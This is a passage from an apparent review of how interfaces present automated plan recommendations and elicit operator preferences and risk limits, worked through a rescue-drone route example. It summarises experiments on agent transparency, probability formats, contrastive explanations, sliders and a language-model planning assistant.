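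The basis of a recommendation also matters. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which inform a decision, from prescriptive ones, which guide the user towards a choice already made. "Route B crashes in 3% of flights" is descriptive and "Take route B" is prescriptive. "Route B gives the best survival with a crash probability of at most 5%" falls between the two. Operators who set the 5% limit themselves see the result of their own rule, and if the designers set it, operators can at least see which rule to question.

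### Which consequences to list

Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which researchers have used in many later experiments to decide what to show on the screen. An agent here is software that plans or acts with some independence, and transparency is how well an interface lets the operator understand the agent's intentions, reasoning and expected results. The model adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next.

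| Level | What the interface shows | The rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | Route B, 16 minutes, ready for take-off |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | A exceeds the 5% crash limit, and B gives the best survival among the rest |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | A 77.8% chance of survival and a 3% chance of a crash, with the range of error for each |

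Experimenters often split level 3 and add the uncertainty as a separate step, because a display can show an expected outcome without showing how far off it might be. The levels also don't build on one another as they do in Endsley's account. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. They also don't expect transparency to always raise trust, because an operator should trust the agent less if a display reveals that the agent is unreliable.

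The model mainly describes how to present one plan. An operator who has to choose needs the same information about every route, and especially the differences between them. Chen and colleagues mention this as "broadening", which lets operators compare several solutions in a what-if mode. For the drone, level 1 becomes a map with four lines and level 3 becomes a table. Level 2 shrinks because the operator does part of the reasoning, but it still has to include the assumptions behind the figures. For example, an operator who has just heard that the hiker is bleeding heavily needs to know that the planner assumed a loss of one point per minute.

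Graphics can show some consequences more clearly than text. Chen and colleagues describe a display, proposed by Kilgore and Voshell, in which the vehicles that can reach a target soonest have the largest icons and those less suited to the task look fainter. An operator can then see at a glance why the software passed over the nearest vehicle. However, Chen and colleagues expected people to struggle to learn a different icon, designed to show five levels of evidence about risk and trust through colour and position, because it had so many combinations.

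### Percentages, frequencies and ranges

Route B's arrival rate is 97% and Route C's is 99.5%, which looks like a small difference. It looks larger when the same figures are given as odds of arriving, about 32 to 1 and 199 to 1, or as crashes per 1,000 flights, 30 and 5. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which an increase from 0.95 to 0.99 seems slight but the same increase written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. They report that people misread probabilities close to 0 or 1, which is a problem for a display of crash risks because most of its figures are close to 0.

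Frequencies such as "30 in 1,000" are a common remedy. Chen and colleagues reviewed one study in which frequencies improved people's reasoning about probabilities and another in which they did not remove the usual errors. An interface that uses frequencies should keep the same base for every option. If it shows "1 in 33" for B and "1 in 200" for C, the operator has to compare denominators and, when hurried, may mistake the larger number for the larger risk.

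Whether a display counts successes or failures also matters. In the framing research that Chen and colleagues cite, people took more risks to avoid a certain loss when options were described as losses, and preferred the safer option when the same options were described as gains. Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays present the chance of success. But that replaces one bias with the opposite one, and for the drone it might tilt operators towards C. Showing that 778 hikers in 1,000 survive on route B and 222 die takes little more space and favours neither description.

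Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges or confidence limits in place of single probabilities. Suppose the 3% for route B came from three crashes in 100 test flights, and the 8% for route A came from eight crashes in 100. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 1% to 8.5% for B and 4% to 15% for A, which overlap too much for the tests to reliably show that A is more dangerous. With ten times as many flights and the same crash rates, the intervals would narrow to about 2% to 4% for B and 6% to 10% for A. A display that shows only "3%" and "8%" looks the same in both cases. The intervals cover only the error from limited testing, and they will be too narrow if the test flights took place in better weather than today's.

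Chen and colleagues describe an air traffic control experiment in which graphical limits around the automation's strategies worked better than a single probability, even when the probability came with the logic behind it. Adding projected flight paths to the display did not significantly improve accuracy further. In an experiment with bets on basketball games, people sometimes chose better with verbal cues than with probabilities. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 and acknowledge that the literature is far from clear on the best format, so their advice is better treated as options to test than as a standard.

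Colours are quick to read but need thresholds. If the interface turns a route red at a crash probability of 5%, only route A turns red, and the designers have set a risk limit without asking the operator. Colours are less of a problem when they show something other than the trade-off, such as the age of the weather report behind a figure.

### A display for the four routes

The following display puts these points together for the rescue drone. It assumes that each crash probability came from 1,000 test flights.

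| Route | Flight time | Crashes in 1,000 flights (range) | Hikers in 1,000 who survive / die | Survival if the drone arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 min | 80 (65–98) | 814 / 186 | 85% |
| B | 16 min | 30 (21–43) | 778 / 222 | 79% |
| E | 23 min | 20 (13–31) | 714 / 286 | 72% |
| C | 25 min | 5 (2–12) | 699 / 301 | 70% |

Sorting the rows by flight time helps the operator compare the routes. Since none of the four routes dominates another, this also sorts them by crash risk in the opposite direction, so each step down the table means fewer crashes but also fewer survivors. The operator can then see how the tradeoff changes from row to row. Moving from A to B avoids 50 crashes and loses 36 survivors, moving from B to E avoids only 10 and loses about 65, and moving from E to C avoids 15 and loses 15. The ranges for B and E overlap, so an operator who chose E over B would give up about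 65 survivors for a reduction in crashes that the tests have not firmly established.

| Element | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Map with the four routes | Lets the operator apply local knowledge, such as a crowd under route A |
| Flight time | Shows when the drone will be free for another patient |
| Crashes in 1,000 flights | Puts every crash risk on the same base |
| Range in brackets | Shows how much testing supports the figure |
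| Survivors and deaths | Avoids favouring either a gain or a loss |
| Survival if the drone arrives | Separates the cost of delay from the cost of a crash |
| "Assumes one point of survival lost per minute" | Gives the operator a reason to override the ranking if the hiker's condition differs |
| "Route D hidden: slower and riskier than B" | Lets the operator recover a route if the planner has left out an objective |
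| A mark beside B, with its rule | Speeds up an urgent decision and identifies the trade-off behind the recommendation |

The last element, the mark, is the most doubtful because an operator who sees it first may never read the rows. One compromise would be to show the mark only if the operator has already set a risk limit, because otherwise the designers' rule determines where it appears. No experiment has tested this display.

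### Experiments with a recommended plan

Several laboratories have tested whether fuller displays lead to better decisions. In Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. An agent offered them two plans for each mission and recommended plan A. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions, each block at a different level of transparency. In three of the eight missions in each block, outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report made the recommendation wrong. This resembles the case in which the drone's operator knows about the crowd under route A and the planner does not.

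*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, describes the three displays. The simplest showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty, using transparent wedges and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Proper use rose by 11 percentage points to 87% when the display included reasoning. It was 89% when the display also included uncertainty, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

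These figures need a baseline. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have chosen correctly in five of eight missions, or 62.5%, with a perfect score for proper use and no correct rejections at all. A participant who accepts 87% of the right recommendations does better than that only by rejecting more than about 22% of the wrong ones:

0.625 × 0.87 + 0.375 × r > 0.625, so r > 0.22.

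Mercado and colleagues report that performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency, while workload did not.

The IMPACT project (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) tested similar displays. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants used a team of unmanned vehicles to defend a base, with help from an agent. They performed better when the display also showed the agent's reasoning, and then the uncertainties in its plans, and they did not perceive a significant increase in workload. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming* (Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues, 2017), an overlapping team found that what they call critical framing improved people's opinion of the agent and their trust in it at every level of transparency,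 most clearly when the display gave little information. Because wording can raise trust even in a display that gives little information, designers who judge displays by trust ratings alone could easily choose the wrong one.

Usability ratings are not a reliable guide either. In Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), usability appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty, although performance rose. According to Bhaskara, the uncertainty statements in that experiment gave both what was unknown and what the agent assumed instead. For example, it was unknown how long a search for a man would take, and the agent assumed that he would be found quickly. Such a statement is useful to an operator who has reason to doubt the assumption, but it also gives the operator more to read.

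Studies disagree about whether fuller displays slow people down. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time, and Bhaskara's review of five studies found no clear effect. In the base-defence experiment, however, response time rose along with performance, and Stowers and colleagues attributed the slower responses to the extra information people had to process. (The papers from the IMPACT project may share participants, so they should not all be counted as independent evidence.) In a 2024 Australian experiment, described below, people decided about a second faster with the fuller display. The results may differ because some additions, such as a sentence about uncertainty, give the operator more to think about, while others, such as a graph of finished calculations, can save the operator from doing the calculations.

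In all these experiments, one plan was correct because the instructions specified what the mission required. The choice between A and B for the hiker has no correct answer until somebody decides how bad a crash is. The results therefore show that displays can help people check a plan against given priorities, but it's much less clear that they help people decide what the priorities should be.

### Explaining a plan by its alternatives

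Sukkerd and colleagues use the alternatives found by their constrained planning method, described earlier, to explain the robot's chosen plan. This is called contrastive explanation, because it answers the question "why this plan and not that one?" Their software fills in a sentence template with what an alternative would improve, by how much, and what would get worse, then adds that the improvement was not worth the loss. It also shows the alternative on a map. In their example, the robot could have arrived five minutes sooner, but the expected number of collisions would have been 0.4 higher. For the drone, an explanation of B might read: "Route C would lower the crash probability by 2.5 points, but it would take nine minutes longer and lower the hiker's chance of survival by about eight points. The lower crash risk is not worth that loss."

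The last sentence of the template only repeats the weights in words and doesn't justify anything. But it shows the operator exactly where to disagree, which a list of reasons in favour of B would not. If no available plan improves on some objective, the explanation describes the value as already the best possible, so the operator need not look for a trade-off there.

When the software searches for a plan that improves objective i, it lowers that objective's weight in the cost formula. It can also treat its target θᵢ for the objective as a soft ceiling, instead of the strict one described earlier, so as not to skip a reasonable compromise:

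minimise (cost of the plan) + φ(v), subject to Qᵢ ≤ θᵢ + v, Qᵢ ≤ Dᵢ and v ≥ 0.

Here Qᵢ is the alternative's value for objective i, Dᵢ is the original plan's value, v is the amount by which the alternative misses the target, and φ is the penalty for missing it. Suppose the planner starts from B, sets a target of 1.5% for the crash probability and measures cost in points of survival lost. A strict ceiling gives C, because E's 2% is too high. With a soft ceiling and a penalty of 4v², the total is 9.0 for B, 6.5 + 1.0 = 7.5 for E and 8.0 for C, so the planner shows the operator E. If the penalty is proportional to v, no rate gives E the lowest total, for much the same reason that a weighted sum could not select it. If the penalty is too weak, the search returns B and finds no alternative. Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice of target and penalty open, but suggest that the target might come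 from a user's question.

The study tested the explanations on 106 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Each participant was to treat a list of prices for the three objectives, such as $1 per second of travel time, as their own preference. They then saw three delivery routes that a robot proposed and judged whether each was the best available at those prices. Across the study, half of the routes were the best ones, and the others came from a planner with different priorities. The 49 participants in the control group saw each route on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw one to three alternatives with contrastive explanations.

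The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Sukkerd and colleagues also describe participants as 3.8 times "more likely" to be correct, but odds are not probabilities, and a probability above 27% cannot grow by that factor. Their regression coefficients imply these rates for a typical participant and question:

| Proposed route | Without explanations | With explanations |
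|---|---|---|
| Best at the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

The 44% is the most worrying figure, because it means that without alternatives to look at, a typical participant would miss a badly matched plan more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. People were also no less confident when the plan did not match their prices. Overall, the explanations raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also added 1.72 points to a combined score from −4 to +4, which rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises it in wrong ones, so the extra confidence was mostly in correct answers.

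The experiment does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of showing the alternatives. Participants could use a calculator, so anyone who saw the figures for another route could price it and compare the totals. A plain table of the same routes, without the sentences, might have worked as well, but no group saw one. This hardly weakens the result for display design, since the result supports showing alternatives either way. The price lists are a more serious limitation, because an operator trying to save a real hiker does not start with a dollar value for each objective.

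Figures alone may also not tell the operator why the plans differ. If C takes nine minutes longer than B, the explanation could be thousands of waypoints or simply that C goes round the mountain. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) asked people to explain why adding a constraint to a problem changed the quality of the plan. The participants left out details and explained the difference using a simplified version of the problem. Krarup and colleagues identified properties of these simplifications that software could use to generate explanations. The study was qualitative and looked at how people explain, so it doesn't show whether such explanations help operators choose better.

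### When more information leads to less checking

Fuller displays can also make operators less careful. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on complacency, the tendency to accept an agent's suggestions without enough checking. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, and an agent sometimes suggested a different route. In the first experiment, participants had information only about the current route. Access to the agent's reasoning, such as a report of dense fog ahead, reduced complacent behaviour. Bhaskara explains that the fullest display in the team's convoy task also showed when the agent had received each report. With that display, complacency rose again and performance fell. The added times seem to have created ambiguity, since a report of fog from an hour ago may no longer be true.

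In the second experiment, where participants had information about both the current route and the suggested one, the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. For the drone, this suggests that information about every route should take priority over the planner's reasons, and that an item such as the age of a weather report should be shown only if the operator can tell what to do about it. Bhaskara describes a similar result from a study of a robot that accompanies soldiers. Displaying reasoning and predicted outcomes improved participants' situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also included uncertainty.

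In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles in each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on three factors (travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect it), whose weights were fixed for each mission, and on conditions such as rain. Software recommended one vehicle and was right in 75% of missions. In one half of the session, the display showed only how the software weighted the three factors. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of its calculations. If the software had failed to account for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so an attentive participant could catch the error.

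Among participants who saw no statement of the software's confidence, the fuller display raised proper use from 85% to 91%, while correct rejections barely changed, from 72% to 73%. People became better overall at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree, and nearly all the benefit came from accepting good advice more often. Since three in four recommendations were right, overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 86.5%. Always agreeing would have given 75%. The same group had scored 84% without any recommendation, in a few practice missions at the start. The small number and early timing of those missions make the comparison rough, but it suggests that a recommendation with little explanation may not have helped people do better than they could alone.

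About half of the participants also saw a statement that the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%, and the figures were accurate. On average the statements made no difference to accuracy, workload or trust, though people did respond to them:

| Stated confidence | Advice that was right | Proper use | Correct rejection | Overall accuracy |
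|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat | 60% | 87% | 74% | about 82% |
| Highly | 90% | 91% | 64% | about 88% |

The last column follows from the others. On the "somewhat" missions, checking the advice raised accuracy well above the 60% that automatic agreement would have achieved. On the "highly" missions, the participants scored slightly below the 90% they would have reached by agreeing every time. They rejected a little good advice and still accepted more than a third of the bad. An operator using these statements to make as many correct choices as possible would perhaps have stopped checking highly confident advice altogether. That is a poor policy if a single wrong choice can kill somebody, and the operator cannot tell from a statement of confidence which kind of mistake to expect.

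## Asking for a preference or a risk limit

The displays described so far help an operator check a plan against priorities someone has already stated. If the priorities are to be the operator's own, the interface has to ask for them. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for any procedure for finding out a person's preferences or risk tolerance. The rescue drone's designers could choose among at least six forms of elicitation.

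| What the interface asks for | What the operator must understand | What the planner gets | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, such as 20% survival and 80% safety | How the software turns percentages into a route | A ranking of every route | The setting selects a route the operator did not expect |
| A risk limit, such as a 5% crash probability | What the 5% is a percentage of | A list of routes to exclude | The operator and the software assume different units |
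| A named mode, such as "Careful" | What the designers meant by the name | One of a few ready-made settings | The operator reads the name differently |
| A choice between plans, such as B over A and C | The consequences of those plans | A range of weights that would explain the choice | The range is too wide, or the operator had another reason |
| A request in plain language | How the software interpreted the request | A guess at a weight, limit or priority | The guess is wrong and looks plausible |
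| A questionnaire about risk | The questions | A score for the person | The score has little to do with this kind of decision |

### Sliders and other ways to enter weights

Researchers have compared few interfaces of this kind with alternatives. One they have compared is the palette on which an operator mixes "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely". *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) tested it alongside three other designs. On the palette, the operator drags dabs of colour together, and each adverb's share of the drags becomes its share of the setting. The second design has three sliders that always add up to 100. If they stand at 33, 33 and 34 and the operator moves the last one to 60, the other two drop to 20 each. The third, the prism, is a coloured triangle with an adverb at each corner, and every point in it is one mixture. With the fourth, waypoints,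 the operator draws a path by marking places for the robot to visit, and graphs compare that path with the best and worst of the planner's paths.

The 24 participants, 23 of them university students, watched a 19-minute tutorial and then carried out written commands with each design. One command required a path that hid the robot from the enemy and kept it away from buildings, regardless of the path's length.

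| Design | Accuracy | Time from first to last click | Workload | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palette | At least 90% | Shortest, with sliders | Lowest, with sliders | First |
| Sliders | At least 90% | Shortest, with the palette | Lowest, with the palette | Second |
| Prism | At least 90% | Longer | Higher | Third |
| Waypoints | Lower than the others | Longest | Highest on most scales | Last |

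The waypoints design did badly partly because people had to both plan a path and balance the objectives. Shaikh and Goodrich suspect that participants did not know where to click on the prism. Harder tasks took more time and effort but did not significantly lower accuracy. Participants judged the palette less time-consuming than the sliders, although the measured times did not differ significantly. Designers who want a fast interface should therefore measure how long people take as well as ask them.

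The accuracy figures are less reassuring than they look. Shaikh and Goodrich measured accuracy as the cosine similarity between the setting that the command called for, **h**, and the setting that the participant entered, **p**:

cos(**h**, **p**) = (**h** · **p**) / (‖**h**‖ ‖**p**‖).

The result is 1 if the two settings have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. For a command to go quickly and safely, a participant who left the initial equal mixture of all three adverbs unchanged would score 0.82. A score of 90% is therefore only modestly better than doing nothing on such a task. The experimenters also supplied the commands, so the study shows that people can enter a trade-off somebody else has put into words, which is easier than working out one's own.

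### From a setting to a route

Shaikh and Goodrich use the same formula to select the robot's path. The software first scales each objective so that the worst Pareto-optimal path scores 0 and the best scores 1:

scaled value = (value − worst) / (best − worst).

It then picks the path whose scaled values have the highest cosine similarity with the operator's setting. For the rescue drone, route E's scaled survival is (71.36 − 69.85) / (81.40 − 69.85) = 0.13. Its scaled safety, based on crash probability, is (8 − 2) / (8 − 0.5) = 0.80. Suppose the operator sets 20% for survival and 80% for safety.

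| Route | Survival, scaled | Safety, scaled | Cosine similarity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| E | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.997 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Cosine similarity selects E. A weighted sum of the same values selects C, and no choice of weights can make it select E. The weighted product, which raises each scaled value to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, selects B. So the same slider position can send the drone along three different routes, depending on a formula that the operator never sees. Shaikh and Goodrich informally tried four matching rules and found that three of them, including cosine similarity and the weighted product, gave the same results on their robot paths. Perhaps the rules disagree less often when the planner offers many closely spaced paths.

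The three formulas give the percentages different meanings, so none of them is mistaken. In the weighted sum, the setting determines how bad a crash is relative to a death, and 20% to 80% implies that a crash, apart from its effect on the hiker, is as bad as about 6.2 deaths. In the cosine formula, the setting describes the mixture of results that the operator would like, here four parts safety to one part survival. An operator dragging a slider probably has neither meaning clearly in mind. Testers could also easily miss the difference, because both formulas select A if survival's share is above 71% and B if it is between 34% and 68%. They differ mainly between 8% and 33%, where cosine similarity selects E and the weighted sum selects C.

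C's similarity of 0.97 is high, but E's is higher. The accuracy scores in the experiment can also be high when the drone takes the wrong path. An operator who meant 20% survival and 80% safety but entered 0% and 100% would score 0.97 for accuracy, and the drone would take C instead of E. Entering 40% and 60% would score 0.94, and the drone would take B. So an average above 90% doesn't establish that people ended up with the path they were supposed to choose. A better measure would count how often they did, or add up how much worse the wrong paths were.

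Cosine similarity also ignores how good the results are, because it compares only their proportions. The dominated route D has scaled values of 0.16 and 0.53, which are close to the proportion 20 to 80, so its similarity is 0.999. If the planner had not removed D, the formula would have ranked it above every other route, including E. Shaikh and Goodrich avoid this problem by considering only Pareto-optimal paths.

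The scale also depends on which routes are available. With a 50/50 setting, the formula selects B. Suppose fog then closes A, a route the operator was not going to use. B now has both the best survival and the worst safety of the remaining routes, so its scaled values become 1 for survival and 0 for safety. E's become 0.19 and 0.40, and the same setting now selects E. The hiker's chance of survival falls by 6.5 percentage points because a route the operator didn't want was closed. A weight in fixed units, such as two points of survival for each point of crash probability, would have kept B.

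Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, show how hard it is to predict the effect of weights even with two paths. One path for their robot has a travel time of 3.41, a collision cost of 1 and an intrusiveness cost of 3. The other has a travel time of 4, a collision cost of 2 and an intrusiveness cost of 0. They score each objective as one minus its share of the worst possible value, so the shorter travel time scores only 1 − 3.41/4 = 0.15. With equal weights, the second path wins by 0.33 to 0.22, although it is slower and riskier. If they had scaled each objective from 0 to 1, as the palette does, the first path would have won by 0.67 to 0.33. An instruction to treat all three objectives equally can therefore select either path, depending on how the objectives are scaled.

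### Showing what the weights do

One remedy is to show the consequences while the operator adjusts the weights. *What Impact do my Preferences Have* (Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson, 2024) presents a dashboard called OBJUST that does this. The user compares travel time, safety and privacy in pairs using sliders, and the software converts the comparisons into weights. A map then shows the path chosen using these weights, alongside the best path for each objective alone. A table lists the scores of all these paths, and a short text explains the choice.

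Comparing two objectives at a time is easier than dividing 100 points among three, but the answers can contradict one another. Suppose a user rates speed three times as important as safety, and safety twice as important as privacy. Speed should then be six times as important as privacy, which gives it a weight of 67%. If the user instead answers that speed is twice as important as privacy, a common averaging method gives speed a weight of 55%. The software can hide the contradiction in the average, or point out the contradiction and let the user decide which answer to change. The number of questions also grows, from three for three objectives to fifteen for six.

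Before building the dashboard, Wohlrab and colleagues asked seven people to find the best paths with pen and paper. None of them could satisfactorily explain why a path was best unless only one objective counted. Seven people, including four from the earlier group, then used the dashboard on maps with 6 and 37 locations while thinking aloud. All seven strongly agreed that it let them accomplish their tasks, and their explanations improved from task to task. They all found it helpful to see the best path and to compare paths. Fewer people liked the text. Four found the explanation of the choice helpful and two found it unhelpful, and four found the list of important locations unhelpful.

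Wohlrab and colleagues call the study a pilot. It had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The participants also received the weights and had to predict or explain the resulting path, so the sessions tested whether people understood what weights do. It is still unknown whether the dashboard helps people choose weights that match their own preferences. For the rescue drone, the practical lesson is that the interface should show the selected route and its consequences beside the slider, and mark the points at which the route changes. An operator could then see that every position between two marks gives the same route, and would not waste time choosing between 45% and 50%.

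### Risk limits and their units

A risk limit avoids the scaling problem because it uses a quantity that is meaningful on its own. The operator also doesn't have to decide how much survival to give up for a lower crash risk. However, the planner gets less information. A limit of 5% rules out A but doesn't rank B and C. The planner needs another rule to choose between them, such as taking the remaining route with the best survival, and the designers usually supply it.

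The commonest trap is probably the unit. A crash probability of 3% per flight sounds low. If the drone flies 20 such missions and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one crash is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.456, or about 46%.

Over 20 flights, the chance of at least one crash would be about 10% on route C, at 0.5% per flight, and about 81% on route A, at 8% per flight. An operator who thinks of risk per flight and a manager who thinks of risk per month could therefore agree on "5%" and mean very different things. If the manager wants at most a 5% chance of losing a drone in 20 flights, the crash probability of each flight can be only about 0.26%, which none of the routes meets. If the software applies the manager's 5% to each flight separately, the chance of at least one crash over the 20 flights can reach 64%.

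The screen should therefore ask for "at most 5 crashes in 100 flights like this one" and show what that means over a typical month. Both figures are useful because the hiker's chances depend on this flight, while the risk over a month matters to whoever has to replace the drones and to people who live under a route the drones use every day.

A user who gives a number may also mean it as a target rather than a strict limit. In an example from *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a user asks for a delivery time of around 30 minutes. The software treats this as a target and returns a plan that takes 34 minutes and costs €25,000, although a plan that took exactly 30 minutes was available for €100,000. The user may well have preferred the cheaper plan. But an operator who types "around 3%" for a crash probability may mean either a maximum or a target, and the interface needs to ask which before the flight.

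### Named modes

A mode replaces the numbers with a word. The drone might offer "Fast", "Balanced" and "Careful", which select A, B and C. Choosing a mode is quick, and an operator can learn all three in a morning. But the operator can only express a preference among the options the designers chose, and no mode selects E.

The names are also more ambiguous than they seem. An operator thinking about the drone and the people below it would take "Careful" to mean route C, but one thinking about the hiker might take it to mean A, which gives the best chance of survival. Similarly, "safely" in the palette means only that the robot keeps away from obstacles, while "stealthily" covers avoiding enemies, so a commander who asked only for a safe path could get one in full view of the enemy.

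A mode can stay quick to select and be less ambiguous if its button also shows its rule and today's result, for example "Careful: at most 1 crash in 100 flights. Today: route C, 25 minutes, 699 of 1,000 hikers survive." If route C closes, the operator can then see before pressing the button that the mode has no route to offer.

### What one choice reveals

An operator who finds weights too abstract can choose between whole plans, and the planner can infer the weights from that choice. Suppose the operator is shown A, B, C and E and picks B. By the earlier thresholds, preferring B to A puts λ, the weight on a crash, above 0.71, and preferring B to C puts it below 3.19. Rejecting E adds nothing, because it only shows that λ is below 6.47. The upper limit on λ is still more than four times the lower one. The planner can now choose B again from the same routes, but it cannot yet choose between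 a faster route with 80% survival and a 5% crash probability and a slower one with 76% and 3%. The faster route is better if λ is below 2, and the slower one if it is above 2.

The planner could show the operator one more question before the shift: "Would you give up two points of survival to lower the crash probability by one point?" A yes puts λ between 2 and 3.19, and a no puts it between 0.71 and 2. Each well-placed question roughly halves the range, so three would reduce its width from about 2.5 to 0.3. This assumes that the operator answers consistently and that the same λ applies to every flight.

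The other choices give less information about λ. Choosing A gives only an upper bound, and choosing C gives only a lower bound. Choosing E fits no value of λ, so software that assumes a constant λ would have to treat an operator who is sensibly following a 2% limit as confused. Reasons outside the model are an even greater problem. If the operator picks C because a school sports day is taking place under route B, the planner may infer that a crash is worse than 3.19 deaths and plan overly cautious flights for weeks. A "for today only" checkbox beside the choice would be easy to add.

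Vilisov (2017), in *Risk Proneness Estimation Method Developed in Relation to the Decision Taker*, applies the same reasoning to operators of emergency robots. In his example, an operator reads a first assessment of how much work there is at a dangerous site and decides whether to send in a working robot. Holding back every time gives a certain payoff of 4. Sending the robot only when the work looks moderate gives between 3 and 8, and sending it only when the work looks heavy gives between 0 and 10. Vilisov assumes that operators judge a strategy by its worst and best payoffs, with a caution parameter c between 0 and 1 as the weight on the worst:

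score = c × worst + (1 − c) × best.

The three strategies then score 4, 8 − 5c and 10 − 10c. He simulated an operator with c = 0.7, who sends the robot only for moderate work, and recovered a range of 0.5 to 0.7 by trying values in steps of 0.1. Without the steps, the range is 0.4 to 0.8. A somewhat bold operator and a rather cautious one would therefore behave identically in this task, and observing them for longer would not distinguish them. The study involved no real operators. The method also treats the recorded decisions as good ones, which is a strong assumption if the goal is to build the operator's risk attitude into a robot.

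Watching past decisions takes none of the operator's time, but the planner can learn only from choices the operator has faced, which may not include difficult ones. Asking about invented routes can cover those, although people may answer differently than they would if a hiker were really waiting.

### Requests in plain language

A language model can translate "get there quickly, but don't take silly risks" into a setting, so the operator no longer needs to know what a weight is. The translation still has to settle whatever the instruction leaves open. "As safe as possible" could mean the lowest crash probability, which selects C, or the lowest chance that the hiker dies, which selects A. "Keep it safe" might mean the best chance of survival within a 5% limit, which selects B.

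In ParetoChat, which Ceyhan developed at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway and described in October 2026, a language model reads the user's request and chooses a formula, such as a weighted sum or a strict order of priority. Conventional optimization software then computes a plan, and the language model explains the plan and how it interpreted the request. The user can refer to earlier plans, for example by asking for something between the second and the third.

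Ceyhan tested ParetoChat in simulations, with a language model standing in for the user, but not in a study with real users. A hidden formula scored each plan, and the language model could see the score only after receiving the plan. Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two older methods on standard selection problems, such as filling a knapsack with items that serve several objectives. In one method, the user names a desired level for each objective. In the other, NIMBUS, the user says which objectives should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse.

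With ParetoChat, the stand-in looked at about five to seven plans on average, compared with 9 to 25 for the older methods, but the final plans were less consistently good. On knapsack problems with two objectives and a hidden score that was a weighted sum, ParetoChat led to the best plan in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 22 for NIMBUS and 7 for the method based on desired levels. When the hidden score was curved, so that improvements mattered more where results were poor, ParetoChat ended furthest from the best plan on every type of problem. When the stand-in was told to keep going for longer on three-objective knapsacks with a weighted-sum score, the number of runs that reached the best plan rose from 1 to 9 out of 30, while the number of plans inspected and the waiting time roughly doubled.

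Each request took about 35 to 45 seconds of computing. That delay hardly matters in a planning office, but each exchange would lower the hiker's chance of survival by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points, and seven requests would lower it by more than the difference between A and B. Plain language therefore works much better for settings that the operator chooses before a shift than for choices during an emergency.

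The more revealing evidence comes from two historical sets of courier orders. In one session, the user wanted to minimize delivery delay for 449 orders.

| Request | How ParetoChat interpreted it | Delivery delay | Pickup travel time | Pickup delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize delivery delay | 80% weight on delivery delay | 288 min | 633 min | 4 min |
| Go further, and find the minimum | The same weights | 288 min | 633 min | 4 min |
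| The same request again | 90% weight on delivery delay | 285 min | 668 min | 4 min |
| Use a strict order of priority | Delivery delay first | 285 min | 668 min | 10 min |

The user asked for a minimum three times and each time received a compromise. ParetoChat interpreted the request correctly only when the user named the technical method, which a plain-language interface is supposed to make unnecessary. (The last plan is also dominated by the one before it, because the courier software does not guarantee the best solution.) In the other session, ParetoChat treated "Now minimize delivery delay" as a strict priority but "Now minimize pickup duration" as a matter of weights. An operator who inferred the meaning of "minimize" from the first answer would have been wrong about the second.

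Ceyhan's remedy is to keep the chosen formula and weights visible so that the user can correct them, but this helps only if the user can understand them. For the drone, a better confirmation might be: "I took this to mean the lowest crash probability, whatever the effect on the hiker. That gives route C, with 699 survivors in 1,000. Route B would give 778." An operator who meant something else would notice the misunderstanding at once.

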